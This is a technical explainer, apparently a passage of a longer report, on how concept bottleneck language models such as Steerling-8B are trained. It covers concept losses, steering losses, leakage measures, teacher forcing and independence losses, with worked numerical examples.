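The second phase covered 34 concepts. Eight people rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from.

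| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The low scores for the wrong names show that the raters did not approve every plausible name. When a rater scored an Atlas name and a human name for the same list, the Atlas name scored higher with a probability of 0.62. Its lead was smaller for lists that people had found incoherent (0.22 points, against more than 0.5 for the others), which suggests that the names reflect real patterns in the words. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), people likewise judged 83% of GPT-4o's names for the meaning of code clusters to be better than human ones.

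The comparison favours Atlas somewhat, because Mistral had dozens of tags to work from and the people had only the word lists. Still, the study is good evidence that Mistral can name a coherent group of words, though only weak evidence that the labels are on the right passages. If half of the chunks labelled "investing" were about something else, where "dividend" is no more common than usual, the word's lift would fall from 100 to about 50. It would probably still be near the top of the list, so raters would see much the same words and approve the same name.

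### Other sources of concepts

Smaller projects can ask a language model for a list of concepts suited to one task. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model proposes concepts for each class of image, and filters then remove any that are longer than 30 characters or too similar to one already kept. The list in Sun and colleagues' language model has only four news categories. A person can easily check such lists, but they cover only their own task. Debole and colleagues also warn that the lists can include concepts that are irrelevant or impossible to see in a picture. Luo and colleagues aimed for broader coverage in 2024 with a dictionary of 40,000 frequent words and example sentences written by GPT-4. But single words cannot express ideas such as "ranked-choice ballot counting", which is one reason Guide Labs built its own library.

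Expert annotation gives the clearest link between a concept's name and its examples. The bird photographs that Debole and Park both used are labelled with 112 concepts, such as bill shape and body colour, across fewer than 12,000 images. People make mistakes and disagree even when labelling these photographs, and text contains far more to label.

Some properties can be labelled without judgement. The computer-drawn shapes in Debole and colleagues' tests have 42 concepts with known values, because a program set the shape and colour of every object. A bottleneck model trained on those values scored 0.99 for concept accuracy, while models trained with machine supervision scored 0.31 at best. For text, a script can check whether a passage contains a bracket or runs past 100 words. A script could also have labelled some of the concepts that Steerling-8B formed unprompted, such as broken Unicode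 characters. A human or machine reader still has to judge whether a passage is about investing or has a cautious tone.

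## Losses that make a concept appear when its label applies

Atlas labels chunks of about 150 tokens, but the concept module computes an activation for every token. A chunk's "investing" label doesn't specify which tokens should have high activations. The concept loss therefore combines the chunk's activations into one number and compares it with the label.

### From tokens to a chunk

Ismail and colleagues, who call this term the concept presence loss, treat each activation as the probability that the concept is present at that token. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the concept is absent from the whole chunk is the product of the separate probabilities of absence. The probability that it appears at least once is

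P = 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the activation at token *t* and ∏ multiplies over all tokens in the chunk. For the three-token chunk "spread your risk", with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for "investing", P is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.976.

Binary cross-entropy then compares P with the label *y*, which is 1 if the annotator assigned the concept to the chunk and 0 if it did not:

L(concept) = −Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

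The sum runs over all the named concepts, and only one of the two terms counts for each. If the chunk has the label "investing", the loss for that concept is −ln 0.976, or 0.02; if it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.024, or 3.7.

The formula adds up 33,732 such terms, but Guide Labs' technical report gives a concept loss of only 0.002 for Steerling-8B. That must be an average per concept, because a total that small would require almost perfect prediction of every label. Guide Labs gives the concept loss a weight of 1, the same as the text-prediction loss, so dividing by 33,732 gives each concept much less influence on training.

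An average loss this close to zero is also weak evidence that the module predicts concepts well, because nearly all the terms are for absent concepts, and predicting absence is almost always right. If a typical chunk has 15 labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 15/33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.004.

### One strong token or many weak ones

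A single token with an activation of 0.9 is enough to satisfy a label, whatever the activations of the other tokens. This suits the labels, since one phrase can make a paragraph count as being about investing. But weak activations also add up. A hundred tokens at 0.01 give P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, although none of them alone would suggest that the concept was present.

The table shows the loss for several patterns in a chunk of 150 tokens.

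| Activations in the chunk | P | Loss with the label | Loss without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.9, the rest at 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Every token at 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| Every token at 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Every token at 0.001 | 0.14 | 1.97 | 0.15 |
| Every token at 0.000067 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

The first two rows have nearly the same loss but would produce very different explanations. If the fixed factor linking "investing" to a token is 2, an activation of 0.9 adds 1.8 to the token's logit, while an activation of 0.015 adds 0.03. A concept with an activation that small might not be among the 32 named concepts that Steerling-8B uses at each position. The loss would then count the concept as detected even though it contributed nothing to any word in the passage.

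The way the loss changes during training does favour concentration. Working out its slope with respect to the score behind each activation (the number that goes into the sigmoid) shows that a labelled chunk pushes each token's score up by

kₜ × (1 − P) / P

The push on each token is proportional to its current activation. If one token is at 0.5 and 99 others are at 0.01, P is 0.82, and the push is 0.11 on the first token and 0.002 on each of the others. A token that starts with a higher activation therefore tends to move further ahead. As P approaches 1, though, the push fades for all tokens, and the chunk's activation pattern can stay as it is.

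Contrast between chunks also helps. "Dividend" occurs mostly in chunks labelled "investing", while "the" occurs everywhere, so a module that received only single words as input would learn to activate on "dividend". But the hidden state at "the" also carries information about the surrounding passage, so the module can learn to raise the activation slightly at every word of a financial text.

If the loss used the highest activation in the chunk instead of the product, small activations spread across many tokens would no longer satisfy it, since 150 activations of 0.015 would count as 0.015. But each labelled chunk would then train the concept at only one token, and which token might depend on chance early in training.

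### What a missing label costs

The constraint is much stricter for a concept without a label. If activations are equal across a chunk of 150 tokens, each has to stay below about 0.00007 to keep P below 0.01. In the 256-token chunks used for mathematics and code, the limit is about 0.00004. Even a score of −4, or an activation of about 0.02, at all 150 tokens would give the concept a 93% chance of being somewhere in the chunk. Keeping P below 0.01 in that chunk requires scores of around −9.6.

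The reason is that the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln(1 − P) = −ln(1 − k₁) − ln(1 − k₂) − …

This is the ordinary cross-entropy for 150 separate labels, each marking the concept as absent from one token. A positive label doesn't specify where in the chunk the concept appears, but a missing label pushes every token's score down by exactly kₜ, however low the other activations are.

That is not reasonable for Atlas because its labels are positive-only, so a missing label does not mean that the concept is absent. For example, the passage about retirement savings has no "investing" label. If the module detects the concept at one token with an activation of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and the next training step lowers the activation. The loss would have been lower if the module had missed the concept.

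If the annotator misses passages at random, P will be too low for passages about investing, but they would still rank above the others. Suppose the annotator labels 60% of the passages about investing. Across passages that the model cannot tell apart, the expected loss is lowest when P equals the share that carry the label, so the module learns to give them a P of about 0.6 instead of 1. P then estimates the chance that the annotator would assign the label, which is lower than the chance that the concept is present.

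Predictable omissions are harder to correct. The annotator assigns only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, so a passage dense with ideas may not get the "investing" label if other concepts score higher. The same sentence could therefore be labeled "investing" in a simple article but not in a complicated one. A language model that learns this pattern will lower the activation of "investing" in complicated passages and omit the concept from its explanations of them.

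Guide Labs had already used a possible remedy, the positive-unlabelled loss, for the annotator. Using it for the language model too would require estimating how common each of 33,732 concepts really is. A simpler option would be to ignore missing labels for concepts closely related to one that is present, such as "investing" in a chunk labelled "pensions". Outsiders can't check whether the training program does anything like this, because Guide Labs released the code for running Steerling-8B but not the code for training it.

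### Detecting a concept and using it

The concept loss depends on each concept's activation but not on its embedding. Swapping the embeddings of "investing" and "sarcasm" would change neither the activations nor the concept loss. The "investing" concept would still activate on financial passages, but the model would then add the embedding for sarcasm.

The embeddings have to learn their role from the text-prediction loss. Suppose the activation of "investing" is high mainly in financial passages. An embedding that raises the logits of "stock" and "dividend" then helps to predict the words in those passages, so training can move the embedding in that direction. In the technical report, Guide Labs acknowledges that any match between an embedding and the words that express its concept comes from this interaction, because no pretraining loss directly enforces the match. The remainder also weakens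 the interaction, because a poor embedding does not raise the text-prediction loss when the remainder makes up for the concepts' errors.

In a late pretraining checkpoint, Guide Labs added a concept's embedding to the hidden states at masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one onwards, and measured the concept's activation. For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, the activation stayed near zero at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such additions in training. The module's design makes the result less surprising, since the list of numbers that detects a concept is separate from its embedding. The concept loss trained the detector on natural text and did not train it to respond to the embedding.

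### The respond and express losses

To close this gap, Guide Labs added a steering phase to the training stage after pretraining. The software picks a concept, adds its embedding to the hidden states at positions where the concept applies, and trains the model with two new losses.

This requires more precise labels than Atlas supplies. If the software used a chunk label to add "investing" at all 150 tokens, the model would learn to talk about investing even where the text had moved on to something else. Guide Labs therefore used a dataset of about 400 million tokens in which each token is tagged only with the concepts attributed to it. In a sentence about investors diversifying their portfolio, some tokens have several tags, some have one and others have none. The dataset is about 0.03% the size of the pretraining text. The account of the steering phase gives no accuracy figures for these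 tags, although they determine where the model learns to react.

The respond loss raises the concept's activation at the positions where its embedding was added:

L(respond) = −average of ln kₜ

An activation of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, and an activation of 0.9 gives 0.1. The loss links the two lists that pretraining left separate, because it trains the detector to respond to the effect of the concept's own embedding. It doesn't penalise other active concepts. During the steering phase, Guide Labs also switches off the concept loss, which would otherwise discourage unlabelled concepts.

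Even a high activation may not lead to suitable words. The express loss therefore acts on the output, using a list of words that are unusually common in chunks with the concept:

L(express) = −average of ln(total probability of the words on the list)

The lists come from the same measure of lift that Guide Labs used to test concept names on people. Lift is higher for distinctive words like "dividend" than for plain ones like "money", which appear in many other contexts. If the list for "investing" contains "dividend", "portfolio" and "equities", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the total is 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. The loss would be the same if "dividend" had all of the 0.35.

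Training keeps the text-prediction loss so that the output stays coherent, but this loss can conflict with the express loss. Suppose the correct word at a tagged position is "spread", which is not on the list. The text-prediction loss is lowest when "spread" has all the probability, and the express loss is lowest when the listed words together have all of it. If the two losses have equal weight at that position, their sum is lowest when "spread" has half the probability and the listed words together have the other half.

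The published formulas give more weight to the list. Both losses have a weight of 1, but the text-prediction loss is an average over all masked positions, while the express loss is an average over only those with an added embedding. If a fifth of the masked positions have one, the express loss counts five times as much at each of them. The best compromise then gives "spread" a probability of only one in six. The losses conflict only when an embedding has been added, so the model can learn to behave this way under steering and still write normally without it.

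Guide Labs ran four steering phases of 90 steps each soon after the start of this training stage. Each phase went through the 400 million tokens once, for a total of about 1.6 billion, and both losses had levelled off by the fourth phase. Ordinary training followed, partly to keep the steering losses from interfering with other abilities.

To check for side effects, the company compared two runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in the steering phases. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 38.4% with the steering phases and 37.0% without them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 41.5% with them and 43.1% without. The differences are small and in opposite directions, and steering worked better after the added training. Because the steering phases introduced both losses together, the comparison doesn't show what each contributed.

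The two losses also do not establish that a concept's effect in ordinary text matches its name. They train the model's reaction to an embedding added from outside, which the later layers can learn to treat as a signal. The embeddings themselves seem to have changed little. A language model judge rated how well each embedding's favoured tokens matched the concept's name, and the average rating rose from 3.73 to 3.77 out of 5 over the whole training stage.

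### Other ways to train a concept

For a property that a program can measure, developers can replace cross-entropy with squared error:

L = (k − v)²

Here *v* is the measured value. If a passage averages 18 words per sentence, on a scale where 50 words is 1, then *v* is 0.36, and an activation of 0.30 gives a loss of 0.0036. No labels are missing, and the activation represents an amount instead of the chance that a label applies. In principle, squared error could also distinguish a central topic from a passing mention, which Atlas's labels do not. But each concept would need a graded label, and few topics have an obvious unit of measurement.

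Concept activation vector losses, which researchers used with image classifiers in 2023, are mainly of historical interest here. The researchers found a direction in a trained network's hidden states that separated examples of a concept from other images. They then trained the network further, penalising it if its answer was too sensitive to movement along that direction. This could, for example, reduce a classifier's reliance on colour. Unlike the concept presence loss, these losses act on a concept's influence. However, each concept needs its own set of examples, and its direction can become outdated as training changes the hidden states.

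Sparse Concept Anchoring reserves a fixed direction for a concept before training starts. It adds two groups of terms to the main task loss. The first applies to every example and keeps the hidden states spread out on a sphere. The second pulls the few labelled examples of the concept towards its direction. The method does not treat unlabelled examples as negatives, so a missed label does much less harm than in Steerling-8B.

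Its developers tested it on a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. About 83 labelled examples among 96,064 training samples were enough to place red on a chosen axis. Removing the component along that axis while the network ran raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to about 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red turned into mid-grey. Colours at right angles to red, such as lime, were unaffected.

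Permanently deleting the weights for that axis was less selective. It also damaged cyan, because the network had used the opposite end of the axis for other colours. The developers then added a term that pushed all examples away from the axis early in training and weakened later, so that only red could settle there. After that change, deleting the weights damaged red and left cyan intact. Steerling-8B's concept loss attaches a label to a concept but does not reserve space for it. The experiment is a good argument for doing both, but red is a far simpler concept than investing, and the test did not use a transformer or have to fit thousands of concepts into the same space.

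### Crediting any word with the right meaning

A separate group of methods uses "concept" to mean a set of interchangeable words. In "this sticker can be placed here", "attached" and "put" would fit almost as well as "placed", but the usual loss treats only the word in the training text as correct.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for predicting synonyms of a noun, or more general terms such as "dessert" for "cake". Their loss is the average negative log-probability of the words in the set, so it penalizes the model when any of them is unlikely. For a set containing "placed" and "attached", the loss is 2.56 if their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.01, but 1.20 if both are 0.3.

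In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani add up the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

L = −ln(p₁ + p₂ + …)

The two cases now have nearly equal losses, 0.49 and 0.51, because the loss no longer depends on how the words share the probability. The express loss has the same form, but its list contains words typical of a topic, which often can't replace one another. For example, "dividend" and "portfolio" both suit "investing" but mean different things.

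The evidence for averaging is mixed. Iyer and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that their concept models consistently beat ordinary training on seven benchmarks. On one benchmark, models must decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training on a mixture of all the text sources, two of the four models with the modified loss scored 35%, about what guessing would achieve, while the two models with ordinary training scored 85% and 87%. Adding copies of sentences with different nouns often worked better than changing the loss.

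Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each single-token noun, verb or adjective, they took the model's 100 most likely words and kept up to ten with similar meanings in context. After training on about two million tokens, the models' hidden states matched people's judgements of sentence similarity better than those of ordinarily trained models. Replacing the synonyms with random words gave worse results, so the benefit depended on meaning. Accuracy also rose on multiple-choice science questions, but not on tests of common sense.

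The concept loss made perplexity over all tokens about 1 to 2 points worse than ordinary training on the same text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the actual next word, and lower is better. Perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives improved, but this gain did not depend on synonyms, because ordinary training with five times the usual weight on these words improved it even more. That control did worse on sentence similarity, so sentence similarity is better evidence for the concept loss.

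*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) replaces these separate word sets with a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, one of which contains "safety", "protection" and "security". The method splits each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to, and the loss compares each concept's total with a target built from words that fit the context. In the paper's example, the text "practice the following sun" continues with "safety". After ordinary further training, a model with 1 billion parameters gave "safety" a probability of 34% and "protection" 39%. With the added loss, it gave them 26% and 42%. The method beat the baseline models in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment tasks.

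This approach changes which answers count as correct during training. The finished model has no new variable for the concept "safety", and it computes its output the same way as before. Adding up the probabilities of "safety", "protection" and "security" measures how much the model favours that meaning, but this sum can be computed for any language model, including one trained without a concept loss. It summarises what the model is about to write without explaining why.

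## Keeping each concept's content to what its name says

The losses that tie a concept to its label don't limit what else the concept can encode. This allows leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information beyond what its name says. Suppose the "investing" activation is 0.95 when a message comes from a customer of modest means and 0.75 when it comes from a wealthy one. Both values are high, so the concept loss is low, but the rest of the model can use the difference to tell the two customers apart. The opposite failure is overlap, in which the discovered concepts or the remainder repeat what a named concept already encodes. The list of contributions then splits a single reason among several entries.

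In its technical report, Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If "sports" ranked high in the explanation of a career suggestion, a reader would assume that the user's hobbies had mattered, when the real influence might have been the user's gender.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about it, and minimal if it retains no other information. A concept loss rewards sufficiency but has no term for minimality, so a model can predict every concept label correctly and still leak other information.

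### Training the two stages apart or together

How much a bottleneck model leaks depends partly on how its developers train it. In the bank's program from earlier, φ turns a message into concept activations and ψ turns the activations into a decision about a risk warning. With independent training, φ learns from the concept labels, and ψ learns from the same labels, all of them 0 or 1, without seeing φ's output. With sequential training, developers finish φ first and then train ψ on its activations. With joint training, they train both at once on a weighted sum:

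L = L(task) + λL(concept)

Only joint training lets the task loss change the activations. Suppose the bank warns customers who ask about investing unless they are wealthy, and no concept covers wealth. If "investing" is 0.95 for everyone who asks, and half of these customers are wealthy, ψ's best prediction is a 50% probability of a warning, for a loss of 0.69. If φ lowers the activation to 0.75 for wealthy customers, ψ can use the score 20 × (k − 0.85), which is −2 for wealthy customers and 2 for the rest. The task loss drops to 0.13, while the average concept loss rises only from 0.05 to 0.17, so with λ = 1 the leak lowers the total loss.

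Setting λ to 5 would prevent this particular leak, because the leak would then raise the total loss. But if ψ has a weight of 200 instead of 20, activations of 0.95 and 0.93 separate the customers equally well. This smaller leak adds only 0.01 to the concept loss, so λ would have to exceed 50 to prevent it.

Sequential training blocks this route because φ is fully trained before the task loss is applied, but it can still leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and colleagues with finding leakage in joint training, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, with finding it in sequential training. The task in the sequential experiment was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with only two active concepts, one for odd digits and one for even.

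If the digits are 3 and 4, knowing whether an image shows a 3, a 4 or neither determines whether the digit is odd or even for about a fifth of the images. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, so correct concept values allow an accuracy of about 60%. But φ outputs probabilities. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so φ might assign "4" a probability of 0.03 for the 9 and only 0.0001 for the 0. Both values mean "not a 4", but ψ can use such differences to partly infer which digit the image shows.

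Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that natural remedies do not fully work. For instance, rounding the activations to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because the pattern of errors can still carry information. Independent training prevents ψ from learning from these differences. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that it also lowers accuracy, because the two stages cannot adapt to each other.

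In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced the problem to two causes: too few concepts for the task, and a concept predictor that is too simple. They observed that training ψ on probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concept predictions, which makes it harder to correct the model by changing a concept. To address this, they add a side-channel of 0-or-1 values for the missing information and predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. In the bank's program, the side-channel could learn to represent wealth, so "investing" would no longer need to represent it.

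Steerling-8B's discovered concepts can also carry information that the named ones would otherwise have to carry. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) nevertheless treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage, because information about the task reaches the output outside the named concepts. A side-channel may well keep unrelated information out of "investing", but the named concepts then explain less of the decision.

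### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ carry about the answer *y* beyond what the true concepts *c* carry:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about *y* given the variables after the bar. Among the bank's customers who ask about investing, the chance of a warning is 50% given the true concepts, so H(y | c) is 0.69. The leaky activation fully determines whether there is a warning, so H(y | ĉ, c) is zero and the leakage is 0.69.

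Nobody knows these entropies for real data, so the method trains one classifier on *c* and another on *c* and ĉ together, then subtracts the second loss from the first. If the second classifier did only as well as ψ in the example, with a loss of 0.13, the estimate would be 0.56. The estimate depends on how good the classifiers are.

To check the estimate, Makonnen and colleagues generated data with a known amount of leakage. They computed the true concepts from some of the input features and mixed other features into both the "predicted" concepts and the answer. In nearly all settings with 50 or 200 concepts and 500 to 10,000 examples, the estimate fell as intended when fewer features could leak. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the amount of information can't be below zero. In a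 small follow-up, they trained a joint bottleneck model on artificial data and found that leakage fell as λ rose, as in the bank example.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two other measures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with its true value, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, averaged over pairs. Both should be zero if the predictions carry nothing beyond the concept values. The results come from one training run per model:

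| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers that varies with the input, so it can carry more extra information than a single activation can. Steerling-8B's concept embeddings are fixed after training, and only their strength varies with the text. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its answers. Its score near zero is therefore not evidence that its concepts are good.

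*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses models' behaviour to test for leakage, which is information in the concept predictions beyond the named concepts. One test scrambles the concepts so that their values no longer match their meanings. A model that depends on those meanings should then be right only by chance, which is 10% of the time on a set of photographs with ten classes. Another test replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values, which lowers accuracy if the model relies on extra information in its predictions. A "label-free" bottleneck model, which gets its concept values from a vision-language model instead of from labels, leaked strongly. Its output layer used small differences between activations to predict the class.

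All of these measures need reliable ground-truth concept labels, which Steerling-8B lacks. If Atlas failed to label a passage "investing" but the model correctly detected the concept, the entropy measure would count the extra information in the activation as leakage.

Labels can also hide leakage by containing the answer. Sun and colleagues built a text classifier, separate from their text generator, in which ChatGPT lists concepts for each class and a small model scores how similar each concept is to the text. A "correction" step then uses the text's true class to set to zero every concept that ChatGPT listed for a different class. For example, a positive restaurant review that mentions high prices would get a zero for "overpriced". This step raised accuracy by an average of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly to the level of an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain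 to better concept labels, but the corrected labels reveal the class, since only concepts of the correct class can be above zero. The entropy measure would detect no leakage, because once *c* determines *y*, ĉ can add no information about *y*.

One experiment suggests that a concept in this classifier may represent more than its name says. Switching off "overpriced" changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as strongly implying overpricing. For the other 564, that model may have missed a complaint about prices, or the concept may have come to represent general dissatisfaction. People rated how well the texts with the highest activations matched the concept's name at 4.12 out of 5 on average, but those are the texts that a name is most likely to fit.

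### Room for extra information

A long list of concepts leaves much room for leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate classes of images using *d* numbers per image, the classes very probably stay separable when random directions replace the concepts, once the number of concepts is on the order of *d*. A bottleneck can therefore pass on what the predictor needs even when its concepts mean nothing. Steerling-8B has about eight times as many named concepts as numbers in its hidden state.

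Limiting each position in Steerling-8B to 32 named concepts does little to prevent leakage. The choice of 32 concepts from 33,732 can convey up to 364 bits, while specifying one of the 100,281 tokens takes only 17. Anything that does prevent leakage therefore has to come from training.

*Concept Flow Models* instead splits a classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with a few concepts of its own. A tree with *m* decision points would need *m* times as many random concepts to do the same job. The method suits images whose classes form a natural hierarchy, but there is no obvious tree for choosing the next token.

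*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes the training objective to penalise information that the concepts retain about the input, while preserving their information about the answer. The penalty discourages the model from recording incidental details of a message in "investing", but the model could still record a detail that helps with the answer, such as wealth in the bank example. Across six kinds of bottleneck model and three image datasets, the method reduced leakage and improved accuracy. The experiments also showed that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection, so high concept accuracy is weak evidence that leakage is low.

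### True labels for Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B's network and concept module train jointly, which exposes the activations to the pressure in the bank example. Guide Labs acknowledges this and counters it with teacher forcing, the practice of giving a later part of a model the correct values during training instead of an earlier part's predictions. With probability α, the software builds the named sum from the labels:

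k̂(true) = y₁K₁ + y₂K₂ + …

Each *y* is 1 or 0, so in those passes the named sum cannot contain information hidden in the second decimal of an activation. α starts at 1 in pretraining, falls along a cosine curve to 0.5 by the halfway point, and stays there. Keeping it at 1 throughout would amount to independent training, and the output head would never be trained on the predictions it has to use after release.

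The discovered concepts have no labels, so teacher forcing replaces û with the hidden state minus the labelled concepts' part, h − k̂(true). The probability of this replacement falls linearly to 0.5 by the end of pretraining. When both parts are replaced in the same pass, they add up to *h*, and the output head receives the same input as in an ordinary language model. A leak can't improve the prediction in such a pass, but the labels don't affect the prediction either. If the software recomputes the remainder after replacing only the named part, the sum is again *h*, unless dropout removes the remainder.

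The labels also apply to whole chunks, so the substituted value for "investing" is presumably 1 at every token of a labelled chunk, including "the" and "of".

Even so, teacher forcing made a large difference in a trial with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Guide Labs compared a floor of 0.5 for α with a floor of zero. Text prediction and two benchmark scores were nearly the same. But the language model judge that rates how well each concept's name matches its favoured tokens gave an average of about 3.7 out of 5 with the floor of 0.5 and only 2.6 with the floor of zero. With the floor of zero, the score stopped improving early in training.

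This is good evidence that true labels help a concept's embedding acquire the right meaning. It is only indirect evidence about leakage, because the judge rates only the embedding, not the activation. The embedding for "sports" could favour "goal", "league" and "coach" and score a 5, while the concept's activation still depends on the athlete's gender. None of the four interpretability measures that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B would detect this. Outsiders could use the released weights to check whether the "sports" activation predicts gender among passages that are equally about sports.

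After pretraining, Guide Labs lowered α from 0.5 to zero over the last 150 billion tokens, so that the model would train under the conditions in which it would be used. The concepts' names still matched the tokens they favoured, but the protection against leakage shrank as α fell. By the end, the text-prediction loss could act on the activations in every pass.

### When other parts repeat a named concept

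When two concepts overlap, the division of credit between them is arbitrary. In the earlier example, "investing" added 2.6 to the logit of "diversify". If a discovered concept responded to the same passages, training could just as well give 1.3 to each. The total would be unchanged, but the panel would show half of the influence under "investing" and half under a concept identified only by a number. If someone switched off "investing", the model would still recommend diversification.

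The generative bottleneck models that Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024 use an orthogonality loss to help keep each concept's content to what its name says. According to Guide Labs' summary, the loss encourages the embeddings of unlabelled concepts to be at right angles to those of named ones. Embeddings are lists of numbers, and two lists are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 2×0 + 0×1 = 0. For (2, 0) and (1, 1), it is 2×1 + 0×1 = 2, and an orthogonality loss would push this sum towards zero.

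Concepts with orthogonal embeddings can still carry the same information. For example, "investing" could add (2, 0) and a discovered concept could add (0, 1) in exactly the same passages, so each would repeat the other's information. Strict orthogonality is also unlikely to be possible in Steerling-8B. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be orthogonal to one another, and if the 33,732 named embeddings span the whole space, no direction is orthogonal to all of them.

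Guide Labs therefore compares what the two groups of concepts add at each position. Its independence loss takes the named sums k̂ and the discovered sums û from a batch of *B* positions and subtracts the average from each of their *d* entries. It then multiplies every entry of û by every entry of k̂ and adds up these products over the batch, which gives a table of *d* × *d* numbers. The loss is

L(independence) = (sum of the squared table entries) / (d² × (B − 1))

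For example, suppose both sums consist of a single number at three positions, with k̂ equal to 0, 0.5 and 1. If û has the same values, subtracting the averages gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for both. The products add up to 0.5, and the loss is 0.25/2 = 0.125. Training would change û to lower the loss.

Now let û be 1, 0 and 1. Subtracting its average gives 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and the products are −1/6, 0 and 1/6. They add up to zero, so the loss is zero, even though k̂ determines û completely (û is 0 when k̂ is 0.5, and 1 otherwise). The loss detects only straight-line relationships, in which one quantity tends to rise or fall steadily with the other.

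Guide Labs defends this choice because the output head is also linear, and calls linear independence exactly the property that concept attribution needs. That claim seems too strong, because in the second case the panel would attribute to a discovered concept an effect that follows entirely from "investing". A measure that also detects curved relationships would catch this, but it would take more compute.

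Another weakness of the loss is that it changes only the discovered concepts and treats the named ones as fixed. Suppose "sports" has started to encode gender. A discovered concept for gender would then overlap with "sports", and the loss would push the discovered concept away from it, even though gender belongs in the discovered concept. Penalizing overlap can therefore make leakage harder to undo.

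The loss's values are also hard to compare between models. Doubling both k̂ and û multiplies the loss by 16, even though their relationship is the same. The formula also divides by B − 1 rather than (B − 1)², so a larger batch gives a higher value for the same covariance.

### Late overlap in Steerling-8B

The independence loss stayed close to zero for the first two thirds of Steerling-8B's pretraining. It then rose sharply, peaked at about 2.7 and ended at 1.907. Guide Labs noticed the spike during the run but expected it to settle, and completed the planned 1.2 trillion tokens.

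The company's researchers later compared the rise with the training schedules. The average share of masked tokens had been climbing towards 80%, which left little text to work from. Teacher forcing had reached its floor for named concepts and dropped considerably for discovered ones. The researchers concluded that, with less context and fewer true labels, the two groups of concepts came to encode overlapping information. This had not happened in the smaller trial runs.

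The explanation is plausible, but it is based on curves that changed at about the same time. Teacher forcing for named concepts had been at its minimum since the halfway point, well before the rise, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. Guide Labs could have separated the causes by restarting from a checkpoint just before the rise and changing one schedule at a time.

In the next training stage, the company replaced the independence loss with two terms of half the weight each:

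½L(û, k̂) + ½L(ε, k̂)

The term with û still separates discovered concepts from named ones, and the term with ε does the same for the remainder. The ε term became necessary because the discovered concepts now always supplied their own predictions, and according to Guide Labs, the old loss then did not constrain the part of the hidden state that these predictions missed.

By the end of the stage, overlap between named and discovered concepts had fallen 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546. Guide Labs credits the two-term loss, but the same stage also introduced lighter masking, the limits of 32 named and 128 discovered concepts, new data, a falling learning rate and the end of teacher forcing. In its experiments with smaller models, the independence loss fell by a factor of three to ten during the final part of training, which Guide Labs attributed to the limits on concepts and the end of teacher forcing.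 The new loss may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the 19% drop. Overlap also remained far above its level in early pretraining, and the reported figure compares only k̂ with û, so it doesn't show whether the remainder improved.

### An adversarial classifier

Sun and colleagues test more directly whether an unlabelled part of the model contains a named concept. While their text generator trains, they train a linear classifier to predict the text's concept, such as "sport" or "business", from only the output of the generator's unlabelled layer.

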